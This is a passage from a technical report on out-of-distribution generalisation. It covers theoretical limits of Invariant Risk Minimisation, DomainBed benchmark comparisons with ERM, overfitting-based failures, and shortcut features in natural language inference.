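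Let E be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions, and suppose that x is a linear function of the features and the representation is also linear. When $E > d_e$, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier excludes the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$ and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so minimising IRM's objective does not produce an invariant predictor.

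The proof combines the spurious features into one number whose relation to the label happens to be the same in all the training environments. It looks for a direction p such that

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\qquad\text{for every training environment } e$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. This is one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per spurious dimension, so it has a solution when there are no more environments than dimensions. For two Gaussian clusters with opposite means, the best weight is twice the mean divided by the variance. For the feature $p^\top z_e$, that weight is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment, so a single classifier is optimal in all of them.

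Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum divided by √2 has a mean of 2.12 in both environments. If there is also one invariant feature with mean and variance 1, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 84% of the time. Adding the scaled sum raises training accuracy to 99%, but accuracy falls to 7% in a new environment with means (−2, −1). A third training environment with means (1, 1) would have shown that the scaled sum is spurious, because its mean there is only 1.41.

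In this example, the sum alone predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, below the threshold, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can beat the best invariant predictor in training if the constructed feature is informative enough.

With 100 spurious dimensions, their result requires 101 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had derived a stricter condition for linear problems, which requires more than 120 environments if there are also five invariant dimensions. Both numbers are unrealistic for most image or text datasets.

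Meeting the threshold does not guarantee that IRM succeeds outside this model. The two-bit problem meets it, with two training environments and one spurious dimension, yet linear IRM fails. Huh and Baidya point out that Rosenfeld and colleagues' positive result depends on features with Gaussian noise. The noise in the two-bit problem is not Gaussian, because it flips the sign of a bit.

### A representation that is invariant only near the training data

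Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor with a nonlinear representation can have an IRM penalty close to zero and still behave like one trained with ERM in a new environment.

Each training environment produces two clusters of spurious features, centred on $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. In high dimensions, almost all the points in a cluster lie at about the same distance from its centre, so a ball around the centre with a slightly larger radius contains nearly the whole cluster. If an input's spurious features lie inside one of these balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise it outputs all the features, and the classifier applies the weights that ERM would have learned.

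On training data, this predictor is almost always identical to the best invariant one. When the variance is 1, the share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

where ε > 1 controls the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, that is about four inputs in a million. IRM's penalty for the predictor is proportional to the square of this share, so it is smaller still. On the few inputs outside the balls, ERM's weights reduce the training loss, so the objective may even prefer this predictor to the truly invariant one.

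In an environment whose clusters are far from all the training clusters, almost every input falls outside the balls, where the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM. If the spurious correlation also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly 97.5% of inputs or more.

This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. The same construction works against several alternatives to IRM that Rosenfeld and colleagues consider, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to IRM's penalty. These methods check invariance only where there are training examples, so they constrain the predictor very little elsewhere. Something else, such as a bias towards simple functions, would have to make the learner extend the invariant rule to new regions. Training environments that covered the whole range of spurious features would also solve the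 problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do about as well in that case.

### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), two of IRM's four inventors, ran the best-known test of whether such methods help in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, using a common software framework called DomainBed. Two of the datasets, the coloured digits and a set of rotated digits, were artificial. The others contained, for example, photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object.

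They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. For each held-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. On the five non-digit datasets, all methods started from the same large network, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-out examples from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and checks the accuracy there. The third uses examples from the test environment. The table shows accuracies for ERM, IRM and CORAL, a method that makes the means and covariances of a network's features similar across environments:

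| Data used to choose settings | ERM, average | IRM, average | CORAL, average | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| One training environment left out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one percentage point on average. CORAL is an exception in their table, beating ERM by 1.8 points when they leave out one training environment at a time, but they report that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. IRM was slightly worse than ERM on average. With the first selection method, it was 1.2 points worse, and a single dataset, DomainNet, accounts for 1.0 of those points.

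IRM clearly outperformed the other methods on the coloured digits, but only when settings were chosen using data from the test environment. The accuracies in this comparison are averages over all the held-out environments, so they aren't comparable with the reversed-test accuracies from the original experiment.

The benchmark only partly tests what IRM was designed to do. In an earlier version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that the coloured digits are the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mainly changes how the images look. For example, a model trained on photographs may have to recognise a dog in a drawing, but the correct label is still "dog". Several of the datasets have only four environments, which leaves three for training, far fewer than Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold would require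 if there were many spurious dimensions.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also warns that the benchmark's standard procedure may leak information about the test data. DomainBed is still in use, however. *FML-bench* (2026) compares AI research agents, and one of its tasks is to improve on DomainBed's ERM baseline for the coloured digits.

### Explanations for ERM's results

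ERM's strong results in the benchmark came partly from using a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any choice of training method did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on how well the network had learned to classify ImageNet. An older theory bounds the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of how much the environments differ. But *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* found that this theory does not tightly explain the results of ERM models on three common datasets.

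Another explanation is that ordinary training (ERM) already learns the invariant features and goes wrong mainly in the last layer, which weights them. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), among others, have argued that ERM's features are good enough. If so, retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation should restore most of the lost accuracy.

The two-bit problem shows how this could work. With the original flip rates, ERM gives the shape a weight of 0.29 and the colour a weight of 0.60, so its predictions follow the colour and only 10% are correct on the reversed test. Both inputs are available to the last layer. Refitting the two weights on data where colour is unrelated to the target gives 0.5 for shape and 0 for colour, and accuracy on the reversed test rises to 75%.

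Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that several studies found retraining the classifier on a small unbiased subset works very well. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a simple two-layer network trained on data much like the two-bit problem, but with added noise. In this setting, ERM learns both features at once. If the spurious feature is the stronger predictor, its weight grows faster at every step, but the invariant feature's weight keeps growing too.

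Chen and colleagues also show that IRMv1 does not learn new features when it starts from an untrained network. This supports the usual practice of beginning with little or no penalty. It also predicts that IRMv1's final accuracy will depend on how well the initial ERM phase learned the invariant feature. In experiments on the coloured digits, they observed this dependence for IRMv1 and several similar methods. They then developed a way for the ERM phase to learn a wider range of features, and report that it improved these methods on the coloured digits and on six realistic datasets.

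Last-layer retraining solves an easier problem than IRM, because it needs at least some data in which the spurious correlation is absent. It also cannot fully explain the benchmark result, because ERM matched the other methods there with its original last layer. That layer therefore can't have been much worse than theirs.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, consider label noise instead. They analyse a linear classifier with enough random features to memorise its training set. It can rely on the invariant or the spurious features, and must memorise every example those features misclassify. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Spurious features are often simpler and need smaller weights, but relying on them usually means memorising more examples.

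Label noise reduces that disadvantage. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the invariant features predict every correct label, and the spurious feature agrees with 90% of them. Without noise, a classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise 100 examples and one based on the invariant features none. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the numbers become 300 and 250. The difference has halved, so ERM is more likely to settle on the spurious feature. In general, for n examples, spurious agreement γ and a share η of flipped labels, the difference is

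$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

Qiao and Low prove that the spurious solution probably has smaller weights overall if using the spurious features reduces the squared weights by more than this number times the average increase from memorising an example. They also find that IRM and some related methods resist memorising noisy labels.

On this account, invariance methods should help most when labels are noisy and the spurious correlation is strong. The results on coloured digits fit this prediction, since IRMv1 lost its advantage once Choe and colleagues removed the label noise. Qiao and Low also found gains in their synthetic experiments, but when they added label noise to realistic datasets and used pretrained networks, they found no clear evidence that invariance methods did better than ERM. They suggest that ERM's reliance on spurious correlations may be less serious in practice than in constructed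 examples.

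## A linear model with more features than examples

Rosenfeld and colleagues and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data. With limited data, it can fail for a simpler reason, because a large model can fit its training examples perfectly, and IRM's penalty is then zero whichever features the model uses. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that contains all three kinds of feature.

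### The model

In each environment e, the input joins $d_{\text{inv}}$ invariant, $d_s$ spurious and $d_r$ random features:

$$y^e=\gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}}+\varepsilon_{\text{inv}},\qquad x_s^e=y^e\mathbf 1+\alpha^e\odot\varepsilon_s,\qquad x_r=\varepsilon_r$$

The target is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise, and the weights γ are the same in every environment. Each spurious feature is a copy of the target with noise added. The vector $\alpha^e$ sets the amount of noise in environment e, so a spurious feature may correlate strongly with the target in one environment and weakly in another. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The random features are pure noise.

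A binary mask Φ, with a 0 or a 1 for every feature, determines which features the predictor can use:

$$f(x)=v^\top(\Phi\odot x)$$

The original also has a constant term, which is left out here for simplicity. The loss of a mask is the lowest value that any weights v can achieve with it:

$$\hat L(\Phi)=\min_v\sum_e\Big[\hat R^e(v)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_v\hat R^e(v)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat R^e$ is the average squared error on the training examples from environment e. This version of the IRMv1 penalty uses the gradient with respect to all the weights, whereas the original uses the gradient with respect to a single multiplier. IRM finds the invariant features only if the mask that keeps exactly those features has a lower loss than every other mask.

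### Zero loss without invariant features

Let n be the total number of training examples. Fitting all of them exactly means solving n linear equations for the weights on the selected features. If the mask keeps every feature and there are more features than examples, these equations have a solution. They could fail to have one only if some training input were an exact linear combination of the others, and the noise in the features practically rules that out.

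With these weights, every prediction error is zero, so the risk in each environment is zero. The penalty is zero too, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. Neither the risk nor the penalty can be negative, so no mask can have a lower loss, whatever the value of λ. The invariant mask usually has a higher loss, because a few invariant features cannot reproduce the noise in the target.

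The second result follows from repeating the argument without the invariant features. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the equations still have a solution, so a model can reach zero loss using only those features.

Two examples are enough to illustrate this. Suppose each of two environments supplies one example, with one invariant, one spurious and two random features, and the true weight γ is 1:

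| | Invariant | Spurious | Random 1 | Random 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting 1.5 times the first random feature and 0.5 times the second from the spurious feature gives the targets, 3 and 0, exactly, so this rule has zero loss. The correct rule, which predicts the invariant feature's value, is off by 1 in each environment and has a loss of 2 + 20λ. The 20λ is a penalty that arises because noise in the target makes the best weight on the invariant feature 1.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so in this tiny sample the invariant feature appears to be the unstable one.

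Many other rules also have zero loss. If the mask keeps all four features, gradient descent from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, which are 0.22 on the invariant feature, 0.44 on the spurious one, and −0.17 and −0.94 on the random ones. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to ERM doesn't change these final weights, because each step still adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one such combination fits both examples.

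Choosing better environments doesn't help, because the proof depends only on the numbers of features and examples, not on the vectors $\alpha^e$ that describe how the environments differ. With 100 spurious features, 101 environments are enough to meet Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. If each environment has ten examples, there are 1,010 examples in total, so adding 1,000 random features is enough for a perfect fit without any invariant feature. New environments help only if they raise the total number of examples above the number of features.

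### Limiting the number of features

Zhou and colleagues propose *Sparse IRM*, which allows the mask to keep at most K features throughout training. If K is much smaller than the number of examples, no selection of features can fit all the examples by chance. Replacing an invariant feature with a random one then increases the error. A spurious feature may reduce the error, but it incurs a penalty because its best weight differs between environments. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with K equal to the number of invariant features and enough examples, the invariant mask probably has the lowest loss. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

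The limit has to apply during training. An earlier method, MRM, trained the full model first and pruned it afterwards. By then, the invariant features may have little or no weight, and pruning typically removes the smallest weights permanently. In the example above, reducing the four-feature solution to its two largest weights would remove the invariant feature and keep the spurious one.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on the coloured digits with networks of different widths, meaning the number of units in each hidden layer. For networks, the mask applies to individual weights. Each weight has a probability of being kept, which training adjusts, and about half of them remain. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test:

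| Method | 50,000 images, width 160 | 50,000 images, width 640 | 20,000 images, width 160 | 20,000 images, width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.2% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| IRMv1 | 68.5% | 60.2% | 62.4% | 36.8% |
| IRMv1, pruned afterwards (MRM) | 68.3% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| Sparse IRM | 70.0% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| ERM without the colour feature | 72.9% | 74.5% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

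Widening the network reduced IRMv1's accuracy, especially with less data, but increased Sparse IRM's. Sparse IRM's limit does not replace the penalty, since ERM with the same limit reached only 23.5% accuracy at width 640 with 50,000 images.

The linear model's threshold does not apply directly to networks. A network of width 160 has about 88,000 weights, more than there are training images in either dataset, yet IRMv1 did better at that width than at width 64. Having many weights makes it possible for a network to memorise its training data, but training may not lead it to do so.

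Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the networks' representations still contained the colour. They trained a small second network to predict it from the representation, using images in which colour was unrelated to the label. Its accuracy was 89% for IRMv1 and 83% for MRM, but 50% for Sparse IRM, which is no better than chance.

The proof for Sparse IRM contained an error. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, point out that it equates a difference in training loss with a squared distance between weights. This equality does not hold in general for a finite sample when the selected features omit some that matter, and the proof lacks a term for that case. Their corrected analysis requires a number of examples per environment of the order of

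$$\text{poly}(d_{\text{inv}})\,\log\!\big(|\mathcal E|\,d/\delta\big)$$

where d is the total number of features, |𝓔| the number of environments and δ the allowed probability of failure. The main conclusion survives. Irrelevant features add little to the amount of data required, although the requirement grows polynomially with the number of invariant features.

The theorem is about selecting features, which is also different from removing weights inside a network. Du and Banerjee instead restrict the last layer, keeping its largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. On images that pair a photograph with a digit, where the digit is the spurious feature, this raised IRMv1's accuracy from 52.9% to 62.4%, compared with 57.3% for Zhou and colleagues' masks. On coloured digits with ten classes, the masks did better, at 65.2% against 63.0%.

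These experiments only loosely match the theory. Du and Banerjee set just 12% of the weights to zero, which is far from keeping only the invariant features. On the ten-class digits, the network with Zhou and colleagues' masks reached 92% training accuracy, slightly higher than ERM's, so its better test accuracy cannot be due to less overfitting.

A limit on features removes some of them completely, while a penalty may only reduce their influence. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse small models in which whether a shortcut is removed depends on the form of the penalty. Matching the average features across environments can remove the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, but matching only their covariances just shrinks it.

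### Networks that fit their training data

The argument also applies to nonlinear networks. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that any model with zero training loss in every environment solves IRM's original objective, whatever features it uses. Its classifier is optimal in each environment because no loss can be below zero. IRM and ERM then have the same solutions, as do several variants of IRM.

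A nearly perfect fit is enough to keep the penalty small. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) shows that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient were larger, a small change to the classifier would push the loss below zero, which is impossible. A shortcut that predicts almost perfectly in every training environment can therefore escape the penalty without memorisation.

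Lin and colleagues observed this during ordinary training on the coloured digits. They measured an invariance penalty, the variance of the loss between environments, without using it to train the network. The penalty rose while the network learned colour, then fell to almost zero as the network began to memorise the images. At that point, changing the colour still altered 60–70% of the network's predictions on test images. The penalty disappeared sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When they trained networks with IRM penalties, those penalties also vanished, but 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

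Their alternative, *Bayesian IRM*, considers a probability distribution over last-layer classifiers instead of a single best one. It estimates one distribution $q^e$ from each environment's data and another, q, from the pooled data. The penalty for environment e is

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e\mid w)\big]-\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e\mid w)\big]$$

which measures how much better the environment's own classifiers predict its data $D^e$ than the shared ones do. When data are scarce, many classifiers remain plausible, so one that happens to fit perfectly has less influence on the average.

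With 50,000 coloured digits, Bayesian IRM did only slightly better than IRMv1 on the reversed test, scoring 70.0% to IRMv1's 67.5%. With 5,000 digits, it scored 60.0% and IRMv1 scored 26.2%. With 10,000 digits, stronger weight decay and early stopping, which are ordinary precautions against overfitting, raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to 50.7%, still below Bayesian IRM's 66.4%.

Perhaps some other training method could fit all the examples and still be invariant. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings none can. (Fitting every training example is known as *interpolation*.) Their data have two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a class shifts the average input in two perpendicular directions:

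$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big)$$

The shift along $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while the shift along $\mu_s$ is scaled by θ, which varies between environments from −1 to 1. A linear classifier with weights w has an average score for the correct class of $\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$. If the classifier depends on the spurious direction at least as much as on the invariant one, so that $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle \ge \langle w,\mu_c\rangle$, this score is zero or negative in the environment with θ = −1, and the classifier is wrong there at least half the time.

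Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable numbers of dimensions and strengths of the two signals, this happens with probability at least 99% to every learning rule that fits all the examples with some minimum margin. In the same setting, a two-stage method that doesn't interpolate finds a nearly invariant classifier. An invariant classifier that interpolates also exists, but no method can reliably identify it from the training data.

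The proof uses the fact that the data contain no information about directions outside the span of the training inputs. When the number of dimensions is very large, any part of the classifier outside that span will be almost perpendicular to both signals, so the useful part is a weighted sum of training inputs. To give every example a sufficient margin, this sum must put enough weight on the examples from the first environment, where θ = 1, which also adds the spurious direction to the classifier.

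This result is stronger than Zhou and colleagues' or Lin and colleagues' because it covers methods with no IRM penalty. It also requires more specific conditions, so it does not show that every interpolating network will fail on every dataset. The spurious signal generally has to be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one, although the two can be comparable if one environment has few examples or the margin is large.

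### Memorising an irrelevant detail

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, examine how a model learns to associate a label with an unrelated feature. They call such features spurious, but in this report's terms they are random. They surrounded each digit or photograph with its own noise pattern. After training, they showed the network only the pattern and checked whether it still produced the right label.

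Their theory concerns models that are linear in a fixed set of computed features and fit the training data exactly. Consider the model's prediction for one example before and after that example joins the training set. If the earlier prediction was 0.6 and the label is 1, training has to correct it by 0.4. Part of this correction carries over to any input that resembles the example, including its noise pattern alone. If the carry-over factor γ is 0.25, the prediction for the pattern rises by 0.1. More generally, the covariance between the output for the pattern and the label g satisfies

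$$\text{Cov}\le\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(g)}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the expected squared error on new examples. (This γ is unrelated to the weights in the linear model above.) A model that generalises well needs smaller corrections, so it memorises less through irrelevant details.

### Learning features that predict nothing

In all these explanations, the model learns a feature because it reduces the training loss, either through a real correlation with the label or by helping to memorise an example. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes another mechanism, in which networks learn irrelevant features that reduce the loss in neither way.

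Their inputs combine *core* features, which indicate the class, with *background* features, which are independent of it:

$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}}y\,z_j\,m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{bg}}z_j\,m_j$$

The $m_j$ are perpendicular directions, and each $z_j$ is a random strength between 0 and 1. In the new environment, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0, while the core features stay the same. The core features are enough to predict every label, and training draws fresh examples at each step, so memorisation is unnecessary.

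A two-layer network learns the background anyway. Each of its units outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, and an example changes a unit's weights only if the unit is active. For a unit that responds mainly to class 1, examples of class 1 add some of the background to its weights, and examples of class −1 subtract some. In a linear network, these changes cancel because the background is equally strong in both classes. But if the unit is active for 95% of class 1 and only 5% of class −1, the subtractions cancel very little of what is added.

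This does little harm during training. In the new environment, the background is negative and reduces the unit's input. If the core feature contributes 0.5 and the background contributes −0.5, the unit outputs zero and the core signal is lost. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training risk becomes very small while the risk in the new environment stays substantial. They also prove that linear networks do not accumulate background features in this way.

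They found signs of the same mechanism in larger networks. They added a border of red pixels to small photographs, and although the border was unrelated to the class, visualisations of the network's learned features showed clear differences in colour. Their main experiment used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that is unusually robust to distribution shifts. They trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's internal representations of ordinary training images. These networks matched CLIP's accuracy on images similar to the training images, but on test sets related to ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between standard models and CLIP.

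Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, since any in CLIP's representations should affect both networks similarly. But the new network matched CLIP only on the training images, and it may have learned shortcuts for doing so. For example, if most cows in those images stand on grass, it could reproduce part of CLIP's representation of a cow from the green background. It would then fail on images of cows on a beach, where CLIP succeeds. The experiment shows that good target representations are not enough, but it doesn't show that feature contamination is the cause.

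### Telling the two explanations apart

The clearest evidence for spurious correlation is accuracy far below chance. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with 50,000 digits, ERM scored 10.8% on the reversed test. If colour had been unrelated to the label in training, it might have weakened the signal from the shape and pushed accuracy towards 50%, but it would not have made the network systematically choose the wrong answer. The failures that Zhou and colleagues report also occur in a linear model, where feature contamination cannot explain them because it requires nonlinear units.

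Failure after training on plentiful, balanced data would instead point to feature contamination. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical example is such a case, since the background is independent of the label and memorisation plays no part. Breaking the correlation between background and label should largely stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but it would not remove contamination. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same network.

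For language models, the results on perfect fitting matter most in fine-tuning, where a large network often trains repeatedly on a small dataset. If the network fits every example, an invariance penalty could vanish while the model still relies on a shortcut. Pretraining is different because many contexts have several reasonable next tokens, so even an ideal model has a loss well above zero. A pretrained model can still memorise individual passages. Bombari and Mondelli give the example of a model that completes "The address of" followed by a person's name with the actual address. The name contains no general information about addresses, but it can identify one memorised record. The experiments above did not test Sparse IRM or Bayesian IRM on language models, and Zhou and colleagues list language models as future work.

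With feature contamination, by contrast, balancing names, formats or writing styles across labels would not necessarily stop a model from learning them, and an unfamiliar style could weaken its response to the relevant words. But the proofs cover two-layer networks with two classes, which are much simpler than language models. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that pretraining on diverse data reduces the problem by leading models to represent irrelevant features linearly, without removing them. If they are right, a pretrained model that relies on an irrelevant cue after fine-tuning is more likely to have learned it from a correlation in the data.

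## Shortcuts in film reviews, news and biographies

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

A model can ignore a digit's colour and still identify the digit, but some shortcuts in text involve words that the model needs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the title of a film with the word "not". Reviews that mention *Titanic* may be mostly positive, because famous films tend to get good reviews, but putting another title in a given review would not change its verdict. Reviews that contain "not" may be mostly negative, and a model that calls all of them negative is also using a shortcut. However, a model has to take "not" into account to judge "It's not good" correctly.

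Joshi and colleagues define the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let F be 1 if a text contains a given feature, such as a word, and 0 if it does not, and let c be the rest of the text. $Y_1$ is the label that the text would have with the feature, and $Y_0$ the label that it would have with something else in its place. The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to texts that contain the feature and have the label y:

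$$\text{PN}(c)=P\big(Y_0\neq y\ \mid\ F=1,\ Y=y,\ c\big)$$

It is the chance that the label would change if some other word that fits the context took the feature's place. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to texts that lack the feature and have a different label:

$$\text{PS}(c)=P\big(Y_1=y\ \mid\ F=0,\ Y\neq y,\ c\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing a feature of a text would change its label y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce y. Both depend on the context. For example, a film title is usually unnecessary to a review's label, but it is necessary when the review says only that a film is on the level of *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts and call a feature spurious if its average PS is low. They call spurious features irrelevant if their PN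 is low and necessary if it is high. This sense of "spurious" concerns edits to single texts, not changes between environments.

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) uses the example premise "I love dogs", which contradicts the hypothesis "I don't love dogs". Removing the negation from the hypothesis turns the contradiction into an entailment, so the negation is necessary for the contradiction. But the hypotheses "I love cats" and "I don't love cats" are both neutral, so adding a negation is not enough to produce a contradiction.

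The formula for sufficiency doesn't always match this intuition. In one of Joshi and colleagues' artificial tasks, a sequence has the label 1 if its first two symbols are identical or it contains the symbol 2, but not both. They intend the 2 to be a necessary but not sufficient feature. But adding a 2 to any sequence that lacks one and has the label 0 changes the label to 1, so the PS of the 2 is 1. The formula measures the effect of adding a feature, which can differ from how well the feature alone predicts the label.

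A model's prediction should be invariant to an irrelevant word, such as a film title in a review. Requiring the same invariance to a necessary word, such as "not", would give "good" and "not good" the same label, so the model has to respond to the negation in combination with the words around it. Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM) allows this, because a representation that combines "not" with the adjective can have a stable relation to the label even if "not" alone doesn't. Requiring invariance does harm when a method removes the necessary word itself, or when the model can't represent the combination.

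Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction by training RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, and the necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. High overlap often goes with entailment, and changing the shared words usually changes the label. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. Models trained with exclamation marks did about equally well without them, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap and label were unrelated in their training data. Recognising entailment may only require knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same when overlap is high, but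 may require knowing that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low.

They also removed each feature from the model's representation by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could detect it. Removing the punctuation feature hardly changed accuracy on the task, but removing the overlap feature reduced it sharply.

Necessary features also complicate testing. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume high word overlap means entailment. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 94% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap rule.

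### Environments built around a known bias

In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference in three increasingly realistic settings (*IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*). The first used artificial "sentences" of one or two letters. ERM relied on an added letter and got every reversed example wrong, while IRM got them all right.

Next they used real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and trained all the weights of BERT, an earlier pretrained language model. They placed one of three marker tokens before each hypothesis. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

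| Training | Accuracy when 80% of markers match | Accuracy when no marker matches |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| ERM on data without markers | 90.0% | 88.9% |

When no marker matched, IRM closed a little less than half of the gap between ERM and the model that had never seen markers. IRM had less room to improve on ERM than with the coloured digits. BERT could predict about 90% of the labels from the sentences, while the markers matched only 80%, so relying on the markers could add little to ERM's training accuracy.

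The third setting used biases already in the datasets. In SNLI, for example, negation in the hypothesis often goes with contradiction, so a model can predict many labels without the premise. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained another BERT on the hypotheses alone. They split the examples it labelled confidently into those it got right and those it got wrong, then mixed the two groups so that its confident predictions were right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

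IRM scored 2.5 points higher than ERM on test examples where the confident guess was wrong (65.1% against 62.6%), but 6 points lower where the guess was right (91.4% against 97.4%). With the overlap bias in MNLI, IRM gained 1.5 points on the misleading examples, less than its variation from run to run. Accuracy on misleading examples was low partly because these examples are hard, and human annotators had also disagreed about them more often. On HANS, IRM did worse than ERM.

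Dranker and colleagues then varied the bias and the amount of data. IRM tended to beat ERM when many examples contained the biased feature, when that feature strongly predicted the label and when the training set was large. This analysis required smaller datasets, and on these some IRM runs ended close to chance even on the training data. The same collapse to a constant prediction occurs on the coloured digits.

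All these environments differed in a bias that the researchers already knew about. Ready-made categories such as genres would be more convenient. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared many training methods on texts from two sources. In one dataset, again MNLI, the two sources were fiction and all other genres. They sampled the training data so that one label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed the ratio in the test data. On the genre data, methods designed for invariance improved on ERM only slightly and inconsistently.

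On three other datasets, two of clinical notes and one of hate speech, accuracy on the worst-predicted combination of source and label averaged 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. ERM averaged 65% when trained on a smaller set, made by discarding examples until source and label were unrelated.

IRM's condition doesn't suit this problem because the environment is the shortcut. If the text reveals its source, a model can adjust its predictions to each source, as a model trained with ERM does, and incur almost no penalty. The small gain for genres is weak evidence about IRM's value for text in general, but it does show that an obvious way of dividing a dataset can fail to expose the shortcut.

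### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether IRM's success depends on where a shortcut comes from. They distinguish three origins, each involving a label Y and a hidden property Z that leaves a visible trace in the text.

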